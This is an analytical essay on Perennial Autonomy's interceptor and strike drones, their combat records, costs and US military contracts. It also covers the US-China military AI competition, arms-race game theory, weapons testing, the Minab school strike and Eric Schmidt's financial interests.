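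Interceptor drones probably accounted for a small part of the total at the time. By November 2025 Ukrainian defenders had credited Merops with more than 1,000 interceptions, according to Defence Blog's *Eric Schmidt’s drone killer is now protecting U.S. troops in Germany*. If the true number was close to 1,000 and the 90% share was right that summer, interceptor drones of every make had downed at most about 1,100 Shaheds by then. Schmidt and Grant put Russia's production capacity in August at 5,000 a month.

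The pace has since risen sharply. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards $500 million contract to Perennial Autonomy for counter-drone systems* reported that by May 2026 the company claimed more than 4,000 interceptions since mid-2024. That implies up to 3,000 in about six months, which would be a substantial achievement even if crews missed often. Another 90% figure covers all of Ukraine's air defences rather than Schmidt's drones in particular. *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026) reported that the country's overall interception rate rose from 80.2% in December to 90% in March.

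The sales pamphlet claims a direct-hit rate of more than 70% for the Bumblebee when the software steers the final approach. That could mean 70% of launches or 70% of the drones that got close enough to lock onto a target. In the second case, if only half got that close, about 35% of launches would end in a hit, which is still much better than the 10% at most that Schmidt and Grant estimated for an average unit's FPV drones.

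CSIS found that autonomous navigation makes Ukrainian drone strikes in general three to four times more likely to succeed, so a 70% hit rate is believable for crews who would otherwise hit about one time in five. Yet technicians who work with AI-enhanced weapons told The New York Times that these tend to be brittle, limited and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. Both accounts can be right, because the software may well do worse than a good pilot with a clear signal, but it does better than one who has lost the signal.

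Bumblebees had also flown more than 1,000 combat flights by the spring of 2025, according to the pamphlet, and pilots said they had flown thousands more by the end of the year. Some of the more persuasive evidence comes from a Russian technical report on a damaged Bumblebee, which The New York Times obtained. The Russians, who had no reason to flatter the company, praised the drone's electronics, noted the deficiencies of a prototype and predicted that the technology would prove effective. The report is good evidence of sound engineering, but it doesn't provide the missing hit rate.

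### American purchases

The US Army adopted the drones in late 2025, after unmanned aircraft had entered Polish and Romanian airspace. Hepburn writes that it bought 50 Merops systems and, within 48 hours of a demonstration, arranged to receive about $6 million worth of Merops, Hornets and Bumblebees. The Iran war, which began on February 28, 2026, led to a far larger order. Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll told Congress in April that the Army had bought 13,000 Merops interceptors within about eight days. At $15,000 each, that comes to $195 million.

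Rozouvan reported in *US deployed more than 20 Merops C-UASs in CENTCOM for Iran operations* that the systems were working in the region within two weeks of Iran's first counter-strikes. Driscoll had told Bloomberg that the Army sent 10,000 interceptors there, which would be up to 500 for each system. If so, the Army was probably shorter on launchers, radars and trained crews than on interceptors.

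Driscoll called the interceptors "incredible" but did not say how often crews had used them or how many Shaheds they had downed. The company declined to describe their performance in the Middle East. On July 25, the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal, citing Business Insider, reported that US forces had shot down a Shahed with a Merops for the first time. The kill may have happened earlier in the war and only become public that month. If it was recent, Driscoll's praise in April was based on Ukraine's results and the Army's hope of repeating them.

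In May the Pentagon's counter-drone task force gave Perennial a three-year contract for all three drones. The $500 million reported in headlines is a ceiling, according to *Chairman Wicker Commends Pentagon for Accelerating Counter Drone Production with New Contract* (2026), from the Office of Senator Roger Wicker. The Pentagon orders what it wants until it reaches that limit or the three years run out. Army Times' *Pentagon inks $500 million deal with Perennial Autonomy for counter-drone tech* mentions a separate $5.2 million award in January for a newer Bumblebee.

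By October, after just 142 days, Merops had become a "program of record", an established Army programme (Newdick, 2026, *Army Explains How Merops Interceptor Drone Became Program Of Record*). An eight-day wartime purchase is better evidence of urgency than of quality. The later commitments are stronger evidence of quality, because by then the Army had operated the system itself.

### What it costs to stop a Shahed

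Driscoll said that a $15,000 interceptor against a Shahed worth $30,000 to $50,000 put the United States on the "right end of the cost curve". That is true if every interceptor hits, but misses raise the average cost per kill, which is $15,000 divided by the hit rate. The defender spends less than the attacker only if the hit rate is above 50% for a $30,000 Shahed, or 30% for a $50,000 one. At a hit rate of 25%, each kill costs $60,000 on average.

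Cheaper interceptors would break even at a lower hit rate. Militarnyi put the value of the company's September gift to Ukraine at $990,000, which is less than $4,000 per interceptor even if the five ground stations were worth nothing. At $4,000, the break-even hit rate is 8% to 13%. The $990,000 is a donor's valuation rather than a sale price, and it is unclear why the Americans paid almost four times as much per interceptor. Driscoll has said that larger orders could bring the price down to between $3,000 and $5,000.

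If crews recovered and reused half of the interceptors that missed, the break-even rate at the American price would also fall, to between about 18% and 33%. They would probably recover fewer over the sea.

This calculation leaves out the cost of crews, launchers and radar. US forces had to add radars to Merops in the Middle East, and a defence official told Rozouvan that these were particularly helpful when several projectiles were in the air. It also leaves out the damage prevented. Iranian strikes killed American troops, and $60,000 is little to spend on stopping a drone headed for a barracks. The Shahed's price matters more in a long war, when one side may run out of money or weapons before the other.

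Commanders need to compare Merops with the other weapons they could fire. Altman notes that Raytheon's Coyote interceptor costs roughly ten times as much. Even if the Coyote never missed, Merops would cost less per kill as long as it hit more than about one time in ten. That is a low hit rate to require, and the comparison is a stronger economic argument for Merops than the one Driscoll gave.

### The Drone Dominance contests and Chinese parts

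The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program, which buys cheap one-way attack drones through contests called Gauntlets, is the closest thing to an independent test of Schmidt's attack drones. Gauntlet 2 took place at Fort Carson, Colorado, in August 2026. Military personnel were to fly the drones in complex scenarios with electronic warfare after a week of training. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* that they flew 1,858 sorties with 23 models from 19 companies.

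Perennial came first in the "deep strike" category. Terrill (2026) reports in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* that the Pentagon ordered 8,000 drones from Perennial and 14,000 from Neros, a Californian rival that won the close-quarters category and came third in deep strike. These results are better evidence than a pamphlet, because the pilots didn't work for the makers and competitors faced the same trials. But a ranking only shows how the drones compare with each other. Officials announced that all 11 long-range models had reached 15 km, whereas only 24% of drones in Gauntlet 1 had reached 10 km. They did not say how often the drones hit their targets.

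Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026) reported that by August 25, more than five months after the contest, companies had delivered only 13,440 of the 22,320 drones on order. It gave a shortage of permitted parts as the likely cause. Russia and Ukraine make millions of drones a year from cheap Chinese components, but US law bars those components from American military drones. Perennial was the only winner with no deliveries listed, though this may reflect paperwork, since it had taken over the order from Napatree, another firm linked to Schmidt.

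Inside Unmanned Systems' *Inside the Drone Dominance Supply Chain* reports that the industry depends on China most for motors, batteries and flight electronics. Sources told DefenseScoop that most drones on the Pentagon's cleared list had motors sourced from China. According to written testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee, the government expected to start refusing drones with motors or batteries from "covered countries" (chiefly China, Russia, North Korea and Iran) in the programme's second phase.

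Only 19 of 49 companies qualified for Gauntlet 2 at a flying trial in Michigan in June, where company pilots attacked targets with unarmed drones, some of which crashed while trying to enter buildings. Inside Unmanned Systems' *19 Companies Out of 49 Contenders Qualify For Drone Dominance Gauntlet 2* describes a highly competitive event and doesn't attribute the eliminations to Chinese parts. There is much better evidence that the parts ban slows production than that it keeps companies out.

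### Shooting at drones and shooting at people

Merops has the strongest combat record of the three drones, and its use raises the fewest legal difficulties. It intercepts Shahed drones, which have nobody aboard who could surrender, and its crew rarely has to decide whether a person is a lawful target. If the interceptor misses, the usual result is the loss of the interceptor and any harm the Shahed goes on to do. Falling debris and collisions with friendly or civilian aircraft are also risks.

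The Bumblebee crew at Borysivka did have to decide that. If a villager had walked up to the building after the drone lost contact, nobody could have called off the attack. There is no indication that this happened, but a hit rate would not reveal it, because a strike on the chosen building counts as a hit whoever is standing there. Hits on dummies at the trial in Michigan would not reveal such mistakes either, because dummies can't surrender or turn out to be civilians.

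Judging whether these strikes are safe and lawful would require other records, showing who died, how often crews chose the wrong target, and how often the software drifted onto something else after locking on. Peter Asaro, a philosopher and vice chair of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, told The New York Times that letting drones select targets autonomously is "a moral line that should not be crossed". In the Borysivka strike, people chose the building, so the strike did not cross that line.

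The American contract from May covers both jobs. It is for counter-drone systems, but it includes the Hornet, which attacks targets on the ground. There is a case for this, because bombing a launch site or a drone crew also stops drones. But a contract won largely on an interceptor's record is also paying for weapons that kill people.

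## Does competition with China justify moving fast?

Schmidt's case for moving fast rests on competition with China, because a drone's effectiveness alone doesn't make building it urgent. Northrop pointed out in *The Bridge Builder* (2022), a profile of Schmidt, that Congress did not name China when it set up the commission, but the commissioners named it more than 600 times in their final report.

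### Deterrence and drone factories

In its *Final Report*, the US AI commission (NSCAI) warned that China could overtake the United States as the world's leader in AI within a decade "if current trends do not change", and that American forces could lose their technical edge over the same period. It therefore wanted the Pentagon to reach "military AI readiness" by 2025. NSCAI's chapter summary *AI and Warfare* describes this goal modestly, as troops with basic digital skills and the networks and software to use AI in training, exercises and operations, none of which requires a weapon that picks its own targets.

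The best argument for hurrying is deterrence. A government considering an attack on Taiwan, for example, will ask whether it can win before anyone stops it. If its drones and missiles arrive faster than people can track them, defenders without AI will probably lose, and the attacker will know this in advance. The commissioners called facing such an enemy without AI "an invitation to disaster". Even if China does not want a war today, new forces take years to build, so a country that waits for proof that it has fallen behind may act too late.

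Charles Ferguson, a film-maker and technology investor, quantifies the danger in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026). He expects Chinese manufacturers to make 8 to 15 million drones this year, whereas a Pentagon plan from December 2025 aimed for 300,000 by 2027. Chinese firms have also flown displays of more than 30,000 coordinated drones. The manufacturing gap is large, but the Chinese figure covers the whole industry, not only military drones. Drones in a light show follow planned paths and don't face jamming. Ferguson concedes that China is short of combat data to train military AI because it has not fought a war since 1979.

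Jeffrey Ding, a researcher on Chinese AI, told Northrop in 2022 that there was an incentive to "trump up" China's abilities and that the United States had an enduring lead. He also doubted that AI would matter much to national security within a decade, which looks wrong after the wars in Ukraine and Iran. The American lead has lasted so far, but the best Chinese models are only some months behind the best public American ones.

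If China's clearest advantage is its factories, the obvious remedy is to build more of them. An army can get more motors and batteries without cutting short its testing or removing human approval of strikes. Competition with China therefore supports faster production much more strongly than it supports weaker safeguards.

### A game with two countries

Whether rivalry also justifies weaker safeguards depends on what each side gains from weakening them. Suppose two countries can each hold back, keeping full testing and human approval of strikes, or race, giving up some of both to field weapons sooner. The table uses invented numbers to show one country's payoffs, and the other country faces the same choices.

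| This country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 1 |
| Race, if a lead lasts | 4 | 2 |
| Race, if a lead soon fades | 2.5 | 2 |

If a lead lasts, a country whose rival holds back gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back too. If the rival races, the country gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get 2 each, although both would have got 3 by holding back.

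If a lead soon fades because the rival copies it, racing against a restrained rival is worth only 2.5. Mutual restraint is worth 3, so a country that trusts its rival enough will hold back, as in the assurance game. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, on average. Racing is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 0.5*p*. Holding back is better only if *p* is above two-thirds, so even two peaceful countries would both race if each thought the other 60% likely to hold back.

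This is why it is risky to ask the United States to hold back first. China may not do the same, and a country that holds back alone gets the worst result in the table. Schmidt warns of the same outcome when he refers to an "asymmetry of restraint".

But better defences can make holding back alone less bad. If interceptor drones raised its payoff from 1 to 1.75, and nothing else changed, the level of trust required would fall from two-thirds to one-third. Systems like Merops, which shoot at machines, could therefore make it safer to keep human approval for strikes on people. That is a good reason to develop such defences quickly, so that other military AI can be developed more slowly.

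How long a technological lead lasts depends partly on how hard the technology is to copy. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that AI knowledge leaks quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking equipment have lasted for decades, because these depend on capital and on manufacturing skills that are hard to copy. Drones share features with both kinds of technology. Russia copies Ukrainian innovations within six weeks, according to Schmidt, but nobody can copy China's drone industry that fast.

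Arbel and Tokson's argument faces two objections. A brief lead may be enough if a war starts while it lasts, and AI that improves itself could turn a small lead into a lasting one. They doubt the second because they expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the leader, but it deserves more weight now that AI does a growing share of the leading labs' research.

### Cold War echoes

Some critics think talk of a race is part of the problem. Mary Wareham, then coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters in January 2021 that the commission's focus on matching Chinese and Russian investment would only encourage arms races. Michael Klare, in The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*, compared the commission's warnings to Cold War claims of a weapons "gap". The most famous of these claims, the "missile gap", was false.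 American politicians warned around 1960 that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead, but by late 1961 US intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25.

The missile gap precedent is a good reason to ask for evidence of a Chinese lead, but it can't rule one out. American officials overestimated the Soviet missile force partly because they couldn't see it. China's lead in making drones is easy to see in electronics shops, but its progress in military autonomy is much harder to see, so officials could more easily overestimate it.

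Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, disputes that there is an arms race. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) uses a definition under which military spending in an arms race grows by more than 10% a year. AI research took about $5 billion of the Pentagon's 2020 budget, or 0.7%. In a later interview with Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1% and described an "adoption competition", which is won by whoever learns to use the technology best. He also called a total ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic, so he is not really an opponent of the commission.

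As Scharre argues, the competition can be dangerous even when spending is low. He describes a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond in kind. He cites Robert Work, later the commission's vice chair, who asked in 2016 how the United States should respond if its competitors' "Terminators" made decisions, "even if they're bad", faster than its own human-machine teams. If both sides respond by automating, neither gains an advantage and both have less control.

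### What haste does to testing

Scharre worries more that fear of losing leads armies to field weapons before testing them properly. He cites the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. In April 2000, that condition caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline rather than a foreign rival, so the case is better evidence that haste is dangerous than that rivalry causes it.

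The commissioners saw some of this danger. They predicted that Russia and China would field AI systems tested less rigorously than American ones, and warned that these could escalate a conflict by accident. They also asked the Pentagon to improve its own testing. Yet they told defence leaders to "accept higher uncertainty and risk in pursuing new technologies". This advice is sensible for research, where a failed prototype costs money, but dangerous if officials apply it to weapons in the field. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has gone further. Arbel and Tokson quote him as saying that in military AI "speed wins", and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend.

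Accidents can affect the decision to race more than trust does. If accidents, friendly fire and unwanted escalation lower a country's payoff from racing by more than one point, holding back becomes its best choice whatever the rival does. An army in that position should test its weapons properly even if it is certain that China won't. Nobody has measured this loss for autonomous weapons, and it surely varies. It is probably low for an interceptor over open water and much higher for a drone hunting people in a town.

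### What China has done and promised

China publishes little about how it tests autonomous weapons, so outsiders can't confirm the commission's prediction. China's military parade in September 2025 included uncrewed combat aircraft, but a parade doesn't show how much the aircraft can do without a pilot on the ground.

China's diplomatic record is easier to follow, and it is evasive. In 2018 China told the CCW that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons. But its definition covered only weapons that, among other things, nobody could switch off once launched. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would barely restrict China. China abstained in December 2023 when the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons.

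The United States voted for that resolution, but in November 2025 it joined Russia in voting against a later one. Løvold also blames Russia and the United States for blocking legal rules at the November 2026 review conference. This record makes it harder to present American policy as restraint that China refuses to match. It doesn't show that China supports strict limits, because a government can stay quiet while others block them.

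China has made some promises about human control. Xi's 2024 statement with Biden on nuclear weapons is good evidence that Beijing will make such a promise when it wants the same thing as Washington, though not that it would give up a useful conventional weapon.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. "Involved" could mean approving each strike or only launching a drone, so each side could drop most human approval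 and still say it had kept its word.

A channel for reporting AI incidents, which Washington announced after an earlier summit in September, may be more useful. It could stop one side from mistaking a malfunction for an attack, and neither side has to inspect the other's software to use it.

### The school at Minab

The commission's case for trusting the United States with these weapons relied on the Pentagon's "rigorous, existing weapons review and targeting procedures". On the first day of the Iran war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children.

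The Pentagon opened an investigation in March. Members of Congress were still asking for the results in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The military also delayed a related review of the intelligence, according to a CNN report cited in the Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The Pentagon had still not published its findings in late November.

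Most of what the public knows comes from the press. Bloomberg spoke to officials involved in the unreleased review, and *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarised Bloomberg's investigation. The officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan's headline therefore makes AI sound like a more important cause than the officials did.

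The AI system was Palantir's Maven, which helps staff to find and prioritise targets. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That may well be true, since software can process an old image correctly and still lead people to the wrong building. Maven supports human decisions, and people directed the missiles, so this was not a strike by an autonomous weapon. But a Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, that it exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

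Minab is therefore strong evidence that human approval can fail, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether machines should select targets. Newsweek reported that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Many teams worked at once, so each may have had much longer per target, but the pace gives people a reason to trust what is on the screen. The commissioners had hoped AI would reduce mistakes in identifying targets, but it can't do that if nobody updates the pictures.

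One disaster doesn't show that American procedures are worse than Chinese ones, and China has no recent wartime record to compare. Reporters and members of Congress can also press the Pentagon for answers, which is to America's credit. But the commission claimed more than an advantage over China. It said American procedures were capable of ensuring lawful use, and they can do that only while the people and information they depend on are in place. If the reports of staffing cuts are right, the safeguards that the commission praised in 2021 were weaker by 2026.

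### Schmidt's investments

The commission asked the government to spend far more on AI, including $32 billion a year on non-defence research by 2026. Its chairman, Eric Schmidt, had investments in the industry. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022) cited press reports that his venture firm, Innovation Endeavors, had backed military contractors including Rebellion Defense, some of them while he chaired the commission or an earlier Pentagon advisory board. She said Rebellion could receive up to $950 million from the Air Force, but the one Air Force contract that Northrop mentions, from 2021, was worth $1.5 million.

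Schmidt disclosed his finances to the government, but *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) reports that the government withheld all 38 pages of the disclosure from the public. Winters worked for EPIC, a privacy group that had to sue to make the commission open its meetings and records. In a *Witness Disclosure Requirement* form (2023) for a House committee on China, Schmidt named Rebellion as one of the companies he served as a director, officer or adviser, but described his holdings only as "numerous investments".

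Schmidt's spokesperson told Northrop that he followed all conflict-of-interest rules. A spokesperson for the think tank he founded after the commission closed said that commissioners generally avoided discussing individual companies and would recuse themselves if they saw a conflict. Northrop found no evidence that the government had favored companies Schmidt had invested in.

Schmidt also had financial ties to China. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* (2024) reported that in 2019 his foundation put nearly $17 million into a fund linked to Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese investment firm. That September, an employee of his private venture, Schmidt Futures, asked the commission's staff to help find people Schmidt could meet about AI in China "in a personal capacity". A research director replied that they would be happy to help. The watchdog group said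 this might have broken ethics rules on the use of government staff. Schmidt Futures did not respond to its questions.

Hillhouse told Quartz that the portfolio in question contained no Chinese AI companies. Asked what it held at the time of Schmidt's investment, Hillhouse said the portfolio had never held any "pure AI companies". That wording does not rule out firms such as Alibaba, which builds AI but mainly sells other things. Another Schmidt foundation held shares in Alibaba and Tencent, and his spokesperson said an outside manager had chosen them.

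Not all of these interests favour a hard line on China. An investor in American defence companies gains when Washington fears China, but one with Chinese technology shares may lose from the sanctions and export controls that follow. Schmidt founded his drone company two years after the commission took its position on autonomous weapons, so the company can't explain that position. An interest is a reason to check an argument, particularly one that depends on information only the interested person has, but it doesn't refute the argument. Most of the case for racing China rests on public facts about factories, AI models and treaties.

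### Schmidt's later views on racing

For several years Schmidt cited competition with China to oppose almost anything that might slow American AI. In December 2021 he suggested waiting to regulate AI "until something bad happens". In 2023 he said a proposed six-month pause on new models would "simply benefit China".

Schmidt was more cautious in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. Fortune (2025) reported that they opposed a government crash programme for artificial general intelligence modelled on the Manhattan Project. They expected that a rival who feared permanent domination would sabotage such a project, perhaps by attacking its data centres, and proposed deterrence and international cooperation instead. At a Washington conference that June, Schmidt repeated his warnings about how a race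 for AI dominance could go wrong, according to Fortune.

Schmidt's position has changed less than it appears. The 2021 report was mostly about research funding, skilled staff and adoption, and the 2025 paper still urged the United States to secure its own supply of drones. In August 2025 Schmidt and Selina Xu argued in The New York Times that Silicon Valley was too preoccupied with superhuman AI while China was putting existing AI to use. He still wants the United States to compete with China, but more in applying AI than in racing to build superintelligence.

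In one important case, however, he has accepted the critics' main point that trying to win can provoke the attack a country fears. That point is weaker for drones, because no drone is likely to give its owner permanent dominance, so a rival has little reason to bomb a drone factory in peacetime. But drones carry at least as much of the slower danger that two armies will each give up human control because they expect the other to do so, and a short-lived lead is a poor reason to run that risk.
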